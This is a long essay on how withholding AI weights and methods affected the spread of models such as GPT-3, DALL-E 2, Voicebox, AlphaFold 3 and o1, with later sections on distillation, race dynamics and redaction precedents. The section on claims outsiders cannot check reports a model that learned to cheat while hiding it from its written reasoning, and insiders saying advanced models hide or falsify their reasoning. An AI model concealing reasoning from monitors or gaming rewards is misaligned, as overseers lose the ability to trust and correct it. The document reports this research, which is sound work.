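DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build such a model. In his view, they lacked the conviction that it would be useful and that making language models larger would improve them so predictably. GPT-3 convinced them, and readers could draw that conclusion without the hyperparameters or even much of the paper.

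The biggest surge of interest came after people with access to OpenAI's service posted examples of GPT-3's abilities on Twitter, not when OpenAI published the paper. The service reduced misuse risk but increased acceleration risk by advertising the result to competitors.

It is hard to tell how much time this saved the competitors. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues there had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A researcher at an AI safety lab guessed that GPT-3 made other labs move about a year earlier. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. He could not separate the effects of the paper, inside knowledge and the later excitement.

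He also estimated how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was, by combining three figures:

- The average growth in computing power used to train AI models pointed to a model of GPT-3's scale in June 2022, 25 months after the real one. He gave this a weight of 30%, because the largest models always run ahead of the average.
- An adjustment for how far the largest models usually run ahead gave a lead of two months, with a weight of 50%.
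- The researcher's remark about a year gave 12 months, with a weight of 20%.

The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, or about 11 months (5 to 17). The inputs range from 2 to 25 months, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which Cottier chose by judgement.

OpenAI had also published a paper on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve as developers add computing power, data and weights. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published neither this paper nor the GPT-3 paper, someone else would have taken about six months (with a range of one to 18) to discover either those laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities. Publication may therefore have hardly mattered, or it may have given competitors as much as a year and a half.

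For a lab that could already afford to train GPT-3, six months was probably most of the delay that could be achieved. Some researchers who worried about AI risk argued at the time that the GPT-3 paper was more dangerous than the model, because it showed the whole field the benefits of scale. OpenAI held the paper back for about four months, by Cottier's estimate, and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine. He thought both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

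### Who had to wait

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights made little difference to DeepMind, Google and other companies that could train their own models. Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, the only developers to have publicly produced a comparable model were companies that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships between such companies and universities or state bodies. He knew of no comparable model that a university, a very small company, an independent group or a state laboratory had built alone.

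| Who wanted a model like GPT-3 | Wait after the GPT-3 paper | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 7 months | Conviction that it was worthwhile |
| Researchers whom Meta approved | 23 months | Computing power, then expertise |
| Anyone able to run so large a model | About 26 months, until BLOOM | Computing power, then expertise |

Money and skill could partly substitute for each other in replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that replicating it with about $2 million for computing would have required the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs, because the developer could afford few mistakes. With $10 million, about four people with two years' experience training fairly large models would have been enough.

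After BLOOM was released, a skilled programmer could generate 150 million words with it in a day on hardware rented for about $240. The final training run for OPT-175B had cost about 7,000 times as much. Cottier thought that after these releases hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a model like GPT-3 independently.

Many of the people who waited meant no harm. Meta's OPT-175B paper said that restricted access had limited researchers' ability to understand how large language models work and to make them less biased and toxic. BigScience gave a similar reason for building BLOOM. Both projects were partly a response to companies keeping their models closed, which lends some support to Clark's suspicion that withholding a model encourages others to release one.

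Even without the weights, people who lacked their own model could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service. But for about two years they could not study the inside of the model, retrain it freely, or run it where OpenAI could not monitor its use.

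## Did image, voice and protein models go the same way?

After the GPT-3 paper, more than two years passed before people could freely download a model of similar size. In three other fields, developers also published a method and withheld the weights, but outsiders caught up within three to sixteen months. The computing for a copy cost about $5,000 to $600,000.

### Images

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. One network turns the caption into a list of numbers that summarises the picture. A second network, called a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the summary remains. Two more networks enlarge the result.

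An appendix to the paper lists the size of each network, the learning rates and the number of training steps. OpenAI withheld the weights and the training images. It also said little about the public version, which it had changed and trained for longer on a larger, filtered set of images.

OpenAI had shared a little more of an earlier image model. *GLIDE* (2021) came with the weights of a smaller version trained on filtered data. The main image-generating network in DALL-E 2 has the same design as the full-size GLIDE.

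People could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's service. At first about 400 people had access, on the advice of 23 outside researchers who had looked for flaws in the model, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). By 18 May users had made more than 3 million pictures. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every picture, that would mean fewer than 450 confirmed violations.

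Google described its own image model, Imagen, in May 2022, but released neither code nor a demonstration. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, worried about harassment and misinformation. They also said that part of their training data contained pornography and racist slurs, and that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

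The Imagen paper still disclosed a valuable finding. A language model trained only on text was very good at interpreting captions for an image generator, and enlarging it improved the pictures more than enlarging the image network did. Google's researchers had used T5, whose weights the company had released in 2019, so readers could download the language model.

On 22 August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released the code and weights of a third model, Stable Diffusion, as Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) records. This was a little over four months after the DALL-E 2 paper and three months after Imagen's. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had.

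Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $600,000, for 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. With the 256 chips the team used, that is about 24 days. Mostaque guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million chip-hours, which would cost $4 million at the same price. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, DALL-E 2 still performed better at the time.

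Stable Diffusion needed little computing power partly because it mostly processes a compressed version of the image. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the compression divides the height and width by eight and stores four numbers per point instead of three. A 512 by 512 pixel image then takes 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432, a 48-fold reduction.

It is hard to say how much the two papers helped Stable Diffusion. The model card credits Imagen's paper with the idea of using a ready-made text network and leaving it unchanged during training. The network was a version of CLIP, which OpenAI had built and released. But the compression technique came from the team's own earlier research, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and colleagues had posted that research in December 2021, and OpenAI's paper cites and borrows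 from it. The team could probably have built something like Stable Diffusion without OpenAI's paper.

DALL-E 2's fame may have mattered more, as GPT-3's did. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew write that Stability AI confirmed that DALL-E 2 was a principal source of inspiration. OpenAI had anticipated this, warning in a risk document quoted by Vox that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment".

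### Voices

In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, a model that copies a person's voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft did not release the model, and warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. In June Meta described Voicebox and did not release it either. According to The Independent, Meta said it was withholding the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but named no specific harms.

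Meta did publish a detailed paper, *Voicebox* (Le, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), which describes training the model to fill in hidden parts of recordings using the surrounding sound and the full transcript. To copy a voice, a user gives the model a short clip and a new sentence, and the model speaks the sentence as if it were a missing part of the clip. Listeners rated the copies' similarity to the original speaker at 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for genuine recordings of that speaker.

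The main network had 330 million weights, less than a quarter as many as GPT-2, and learned from 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. The paper gives the learning rate, batch size and number of updates.

Microsoft had already made Meta's research harder by withholding VALL-E. Le and colleagues could not get the model, so they left it out of their listening tests and had to compare Voicebox with scores that Microsoft had reported.

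Ecosyste.ms' *Voicebox* shows that outside programmers were posting code for Voicebox by 19 June, three days after press reports of the model, though somebody still had to train it. In September 2023 the start-up Coqui released the weights of XTTS, which could also copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. A closer equivalent, F5-TTS, came in October 2024 from Yushen Chen and colleagues, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It is about the same size as Voicebox and also learned by filling gaps in recordings. The team trained it on eight A100 chips for a little over a week, which would cost about $5,400 at the price Mostaque used.

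Withholding Voicebox kept a particularly good voice-cloning system from the public, but people could already clone voices with other systems. The programmer James Betker had released the weights of Tortoise, a slower system, in 2022. The company ElevenLabs began selling voice cloning in January 2023, and within weeks people were using it to make fake recordings of celebrities saying offensive things.

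### Proteins

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The model predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper described the method in detail and included pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), but no working code or weights. Scientists could run the model on a free website for non-commercial work, but they could make only a limited number of predictions each day and could not test new drug molecules.

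More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting that reviewers and readers could not check the results, and that *Nature* had waived its usual rule on sharing code. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. On 11 November it published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied, for non-commercial work only.

By then others had built their own versions. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released the weights of Chai-1 in September 2024, at first only for non-commercial use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November after about four months of work, and anyone, including drug companies, could use it for any purpose. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, described a third reproduction, Protenix, in January 2025.

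As with GPT-2, the published method had gaps. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that wrote its own version of the code, reported several errors in the pseudocode. Those errors did not delay the better-equipped groups for long.

### How the cases compare

The costs below cover only the final training run. The voice and protein costs are rough because they are calculated from the computing each team reported and Mostaque's price of $4 per chip-hour.

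| Withheld model | Main stated reason | What its developer published | Time to a comparable open model | Computing cost of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Harmful and deceptive pictures | Method with hyperparameters | 4 months (Stable Diffusion) | $600,000 |
| Imagen | Harassment, misinformation, biased and offensive data | Method with main settings | 3 months (Stable Diffusion) | $600,000 |
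| Voicebox | Misuse, with no specific harm named | Method with hyperparameters | 3 months (XTTS) or 16 months (F5-TTS) | $5,400 (F5-TTS) |
| AlphaFold 3 | Isomorphic's drug business | Method with pseudocode | 4 months (Chai-1) or 6 months (Boltz-1) | $370,000 (Chai-1), $120,000 (Boltz-1) |

Cost explains much of the difference from GPT-3. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, 20 times as much as training Stable Diffusion. A start-up or well-funded university group can raise $600,000, but hardly any could have raised $12 million.

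Cost does not explain the order in the table, since Voicebox was the cheapest model to copy but may have taken the longest. That depends on whether XTTS or F5-TTS is counted as its equal, and people can reasonably disagree about this. One likely reason for the delay is that paying customers already had ElevenLabs. Coqui closed a few months after releasing XTTS.

All three fields also had large public collections of data. The nonprofit LAION had gathered links to more than five billion captioned pictures, so having a private collection gave OpenAI little protection. Volunteers had recorded tens of thousands of hours of audiobooks. Biologists have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, for decades, and AlphaFold 3 depended on it.

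Demand for replacements was strongest where the developer excluded customers who could pay. Drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3 on any terms, which gave Chai Discovery and others a ready market. Giving away Stable Diffusion did not deter investors, and Stability AI announced $101 million in funding soon after the release.

### Safety or business

DeepMind's reason for withholding AlphaFold 3 was mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts on subjects including biosecurity, but the later terms suggest that business came first. They let a vetted academic have the weights and barred a drug company, which would be an odd way to guard against biological weapons. (The makers of some other biological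 models left out data on dangerous viruses instead.)

Meta's safety reason is more believable. The company had no voice-cloning product to protect, and a month after withholding Voicebox it released the weights of Llama 2, a language model that cost far more to train. A company trying to keep its technology from rivals is unlikely to withhold the cheaper model and release the more expensive one. Meta may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, which is not quite a safety reason or a commercial one.

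OpenAI's safety and commercial motives are harder to separate, because a paid service would have served both. The company worked hard on DALL-E 2's filters, but The Next Web reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also hoped to launch the model as a product that summer. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to release it because others were catching up.

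### Misuse of the open models

Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case in which someone got DALL-E 2 to make particularly offensive pictures. Stable Diffusion had weaker protection. Stability AI first gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but someone leaked them a few days before the public release. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter for unwanted pictures and a licence that required lawful and ethical use. Users could switch the filter off on their own machines.

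Within months, Reddit banned several forums for AI-generated pornography under its rule against intimate images made without consent. Having the weights mattered because users could then fine-tune the model on three to five photographs of a particular person, which OpenAI's service did not allow.

The practice has since grown. In 2025 Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models tuned to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the variants targeted women. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The charity counts only the videos it finds, but better searching is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

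Withholding the weights does not prevent such abuse if the company running the service permits it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days around the start of 2026. Because users did not have the image model's weights, xAI could still tighten the rules for everyone afterwards.

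Misuse of cloned voices is harder to trace to open models. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned version of President Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said that making it with ElevenLabs' service took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that total does not separate calls with cloned voices from other impostor scams.

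### Whether the delay bought any protection

OpenAI used the four months before Stable Diffusion's release to improve its own filters, which had no effect on images made with other companies' models. Casper and colleagues argue that delays still help because they give regulation and safety research time to catch up. Four months was far too short for that. The United States did not make it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent until May 2025, almost three years after Stable Diffusion's release.

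Meta built a detector alongside Voicebox. Laptop Mag's *You can't use Meta's Voicebox AI* reports that the detector could tell genuine speech from the model's output. But criminals did not have Voicebox, so banks and telephone companies needed a detector for the tools criminals had. Meta's detector might have caught some speech from those tools too, though a detector that works well on one model often does worse on others.

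OpenAI made the clearest attempt to use a delay to get defences in place. In March 2024 it previewed Voice Engine, another voice-copying model, without releasing it widely, and urged banks to stop accepting customers' voices as proof of identity. That defence works whichever model a fraudster uses. In July 2025 Altman told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted voices as proof.

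## What changes when the method is kept secret too?

From GPT-2 to Voicebox, companies that withheld a model still told readers how they had built it. OpenAI stopped doing this for its leading language models in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text and then refined using people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI gave no further details about the model's architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

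### Fewer methods, more test results

Google became more guarded too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. In the same report, one researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. The company had delayed publication before, holding back its Gopher paper for about nine months in 2021.

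Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton score major AI developers each year on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall came from the researchers adding indicators and making several existing ones stricter. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while several other companies lost fewer than ten. Stricter scoring alone is unlikely to explain those differences. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

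OpenAI and Google scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing weights doesn't guarantee a good score. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, scored 32 and 26.

In late 2026 the leading labs still publish long documents, but mostly about how their models behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on data and training, followed by more than sixty on safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and describes other public datasets only in general terms. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, but readers can't calculate the total computing power from that without knowing how long the training took. Anthropic's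 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise opens with judgements about biological, cyber and other risks.

In 2022 Ben Cottier was 70% confident that in each later year the three leading language model developers would be more closed, on average, than they were then. At the time they nearly always published their models' architectures and hyperparameters, but OpenAI stopped within months. Cottier was also 70% confident that for at least five years some developer would stay no more than a year behind the best models and want to make its own widely available. He suggested Meta for that role, but Chinese companies have largely taken it over.

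### What OpenAI revealed about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It published a chart showing that o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each question. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students, an unfinished version of the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model.

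OpenAI kept the algorithm, the rewards and the training problems secret. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly so that competitors could not train on the full version. Competitors could learn that long reasoning works, that reinforcement learning can produce it, and that more computing power was still improving the results. They could also read a handful of complete examples of the reasoning that OpenAI had published, but they still had to find a way to train such a model.

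### How DeepSeek trained R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. Anyone could download the weights and use them for any purpose. DeepSeek also published a paper explaining the method.

DeepSeek began with V3, a general language model it had released in December, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and the program rewarded the ones that were correct and in the right format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its score is

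(*r*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer earns the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

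This procedure alone raised the model's AIME result from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew longer during training, even though it had no examples of long reasoning to copy, but the text was often hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples for further training, which was followed by a last round of reinforcement learning. The paper also describes two approaches that failed: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through branching partial answers as Go programs do. Other developers could save time by not repeating them.

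### What DeepSeek found for itself

DeepSeek published its group-scoring algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have taken the algorithm from that announcement. Mark Chen, who helped lead OpenAI's research, wrote after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1, even though OpenAI had little to gain from crediting a competitor.

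OpenAI's o1 may have influenced DeepSeek's decision to use the algorithm for long reasoning. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with introducing the approach of improving answers through longer reasoning. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1's. Given those dates, DeepSeek could have been working on a reasoning model already, or it could have moved quickly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked.

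Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and described a similar method. Two teams working separately had worked out what OpenAI left out, which suggests that doing so was not very hard for skilled people with enough chips. But their discoveries were not fully independent, since both teams had seen o1 and could read years of published work on step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had shown competitors which line of research to pursue, as the publicity about GPT-3 had done earlier.

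Developers of open-weight models caught up faster after OpenAI stopped publishing its methods:

| Closed model | Method | Comparable open-weight model | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Published | BLOOM (summer 2022) | About 26 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Secret | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1 preview (September 2024) | Secret | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 months |

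This shows that other things affected the wait more than whether a paper listed the hyperparameters. One was ChatGPT's success in late 2022, which brought far more money and people into the field. Secrecy may still have helped, because the later waits might have been even shorter without it.

R1's method spread within days. In January 2025, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used the same kind of training to teach a small open-weight model to solve a number puzzle, with less than $30 of computing.

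### Staff who change employers

An employee who moves to a competitor can bring knowledge that no paper contains, including which experiments failed. Trade secret law forbids employees from taking documents, but they still remember what they learned. California, where many of these companies are based, also bars most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June 2026, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, an author of the original transformer paper who was helping to lead Google's Gemini project. That same month, Anthropic hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold.

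Tighter secrecy may itself encourage researchers to leave, and the company then loses control of what they know. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's difficulty in keeping staff coincided with its stricter publication rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules made people leave, because the people Nolan interviewed also mentioned large pay offers, low morale and a shift from open-ended science to products. But it fits Cottier's guess that researchers prefer employers who let them publish.

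### How much distillation explains

A company can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means training on its answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation has since moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to teams because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it indefinitely.

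In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) through millions of requests, often through middlemen who hid the source. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of that data.

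The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve models to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. DeepSeek could have used their answers when it updated both models later in 2025, but those answers can't explain how the original R1 matched o1, which isn't on the list. DeepSeek may still have used earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of this, and V3 had in any case learned from web pages that contained text written by chatbots.

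The allegation is also hard to judge from the amount of text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion tokens of distilled answers would be less than 0.1% of that. But a small number of good examples can improve a model a great deal. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-weight model solved 72.6% of AIME problems after training on examples from R1, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning instead.

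A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody in the dispute has published an estimate of how much distillation contributed, and both sides have an interest in the answer they give. R1 supports the second view, at least for reasoning in early 2025, because other people repeated the central part of its method. It is much weaker evidence about Moonshot's later Kimi K3, for which the agencies allege heavy use of answers from Claude Fable 5.

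If the official is right, better protection of the interface should widen the gap. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. These measures could hinder outside safety researchers, who also send models large numbers of systematic questions and might not notice altered answers.

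### The gap between closed and open-weight models

The research group Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines models' scores on many tests. In October 2025 it estimated that, since 2023, open-weight models had taken about three months on average to match the best closed ones. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months on individual tests, but the two methods differ too much for the numbers to show a trend. The three-month estimate is now more than a year old, and a single release can change a gap that small.

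It also counts only models that companies have released. OpenAI and Anthropic have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to people who spoke to Mills for the November 2026 article on staff concerns. If a company used a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent came three months after the release, the public would be nine months behind the company. Outsiders can't measure the period of internal use, which matters most for acceleration risk because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

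Open-weight models also reduce the effect of secrecy in the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The public still has capable models, but American companies' decisions to close their methods have changed where many of them come from.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

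Outsiders who can use a closed model can show with one example that it is capable of doing something dangerous, but they can't show that it is safe, because that depends on how it will behave in cases nobody has tried. Studying the model's internal mechanisms might help support a claim of safety, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that even the weights are only sometimes enough for this, because researchers may also need the training data or code.

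Developers read the written reasoning of models like o1 to catch them planning to cheat. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model punished during training for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it. Clean-looking reasoning is therefore good evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to produce it, and an outsider who doesn't know the training method can't tell whether that is the case. Some of the people Mills interviewed said that the most advanced internal models already hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it.

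Companies can reduce this problem without publishing a method by showing it to a few trusted examiners. OpenAI promised in the GPT-4 report to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on what to disclose. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI systems. METR, an American evaluator, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. These examiners can find things the company missed or would rather not report. But the company still decides what they see, and everyone else has to trust the company and the examiners.

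### Rivals who misjudge each other

Companies that don't know how far along their competitors are may take unnecessary risks. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this with a mathematical model in which several developers race to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each developer can improve its chances of winning by spending less effort on safety. The paper compares races in which developers know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or nobody's.

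The result depends on how decisive a small lead is. Suppose two companies are level and either could gain a month by skipping safety tests. In a very decisive race, that month might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 90%. In a less decisive one it might raise it only to 55%, which is hardly worth a disaster. (These numbers are invented.)

Knowing a competitor's progress can make a race more or less dangerous. Companies that discover they are far apart have less reason to compete, because the leader is safe and the follower can't catch up by cutting corners, but if they discover they are close, both may cut corners. In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In the GovAI model, this is true only when races are highly decisive. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs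 the danger of discovering a small one.

DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which suggests that leads were not very decisive in 2025. That would favour openness about capabilities. This could change if AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a lead of a few months might then keep growing. The theoretical model also gives no reason to publish methods. A company can tell its rivals how well an unreleased system performs without revealing how it was trained, though R1 suggests that even such an announcement would give competitors some help.

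### Who gets to use the best models

Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates who spoke to Mills. Some sources described these models as difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, and others want the companies to stop training new models. One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders only products built with them, for example for science or business.

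Keeping the method secret too would protect against misuse by outsiders better than withholding only the weights, since outsiders would have neither the weights nor a method for producing them. It would also leave a few companies with abilities that their customers, competitors and perhaps governments lack, and with the power to decide who benefits. Supervision could be easier because a regulator would have fewer places to inspect, but the regulator would first have to know that a model existed and what it could do.

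For now, much of what the public knows about the dangers of these unreleased models comes from employees who speak anonymously. Several told Mills they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. The companies dispute that they are careless. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

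## Can the dangerous part be cut out and the rest published?

Publishing everything can help attackers, but outsiders can't check what a company says about its models if the company keeps everything secret. Biologists, AI developers and cryptographers have all tried a compromise, removing the part of a finding they consider dangerous and publishing the rest.

### A bird flu paper without its methods

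In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether that could change.

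Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, asked both journals to print the general findings but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work.

OpenAI later did the reverse with GPT-2 and GPT-3, publishing the method and withholding the weights. A reader of the GPT-3 paper still needed millions of dollars' worth of computing to reproduce the model, so the weights were worth guarding. A virologist with the full H5N1 papers would have needed only a suitable laboratory and a moderate budget to repeat the work, so the board wanted to guard the method. The altered viruses stayed in high-security laboratories regardless of what was published.

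In March 2012, after reading revised versions, the board changed its mind and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June.

One reason was that the risk looked smaller after Fouchier made clear that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board also accepted that defenders could use the missing details. Laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks test samples from birds and people, and they could watch for dangerous genetic changes only if they knew which changes mattered.

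Redacting the papers had also proved impractical. The journals had agreed to consider it if the US government found a way to send the full versions to scientists who needed them, but officials never found one that worked. They would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and American laws on exports and freedom of information were also obstacles. Fouchier had already described the general finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and months of news coverage had made it famous. Redaction would therefore have kept the details from many health laboratories while the idea still circulated.

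The reversal doesn't prove that full publication was safe. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce the result. If a system for sharing the details confidentially had already existed, the majority might have voted against full publication.

### Toxic molecules without the list

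Urbina and colleagues reported in 2022 that their drug-design program had proposed thousands of toxic molecules within hours. They did not publish the molecules, which were a data hazard, but describing the experiment still released an idea hazard.

Readers could learn from the published warning alone that the approach is quick and that at least some of the results are real poisons, since they included the nerve agent VX. A skilled computational chemist who hadn't thought of this could repeat the experiment after reading about it. Withholding the list did very little to stop such a person, who could easily produce it again.

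Withholding the list made more difference to people who could not run the program themselves. Even with the list, they would still have had to work out how to make a molecule, get the ingredients and handle the product safely, and nobody had tested the toxicity predictions. Chemists have also known how dangerous VX is since the 1950s, so an attacker did not need AI to learn about it.

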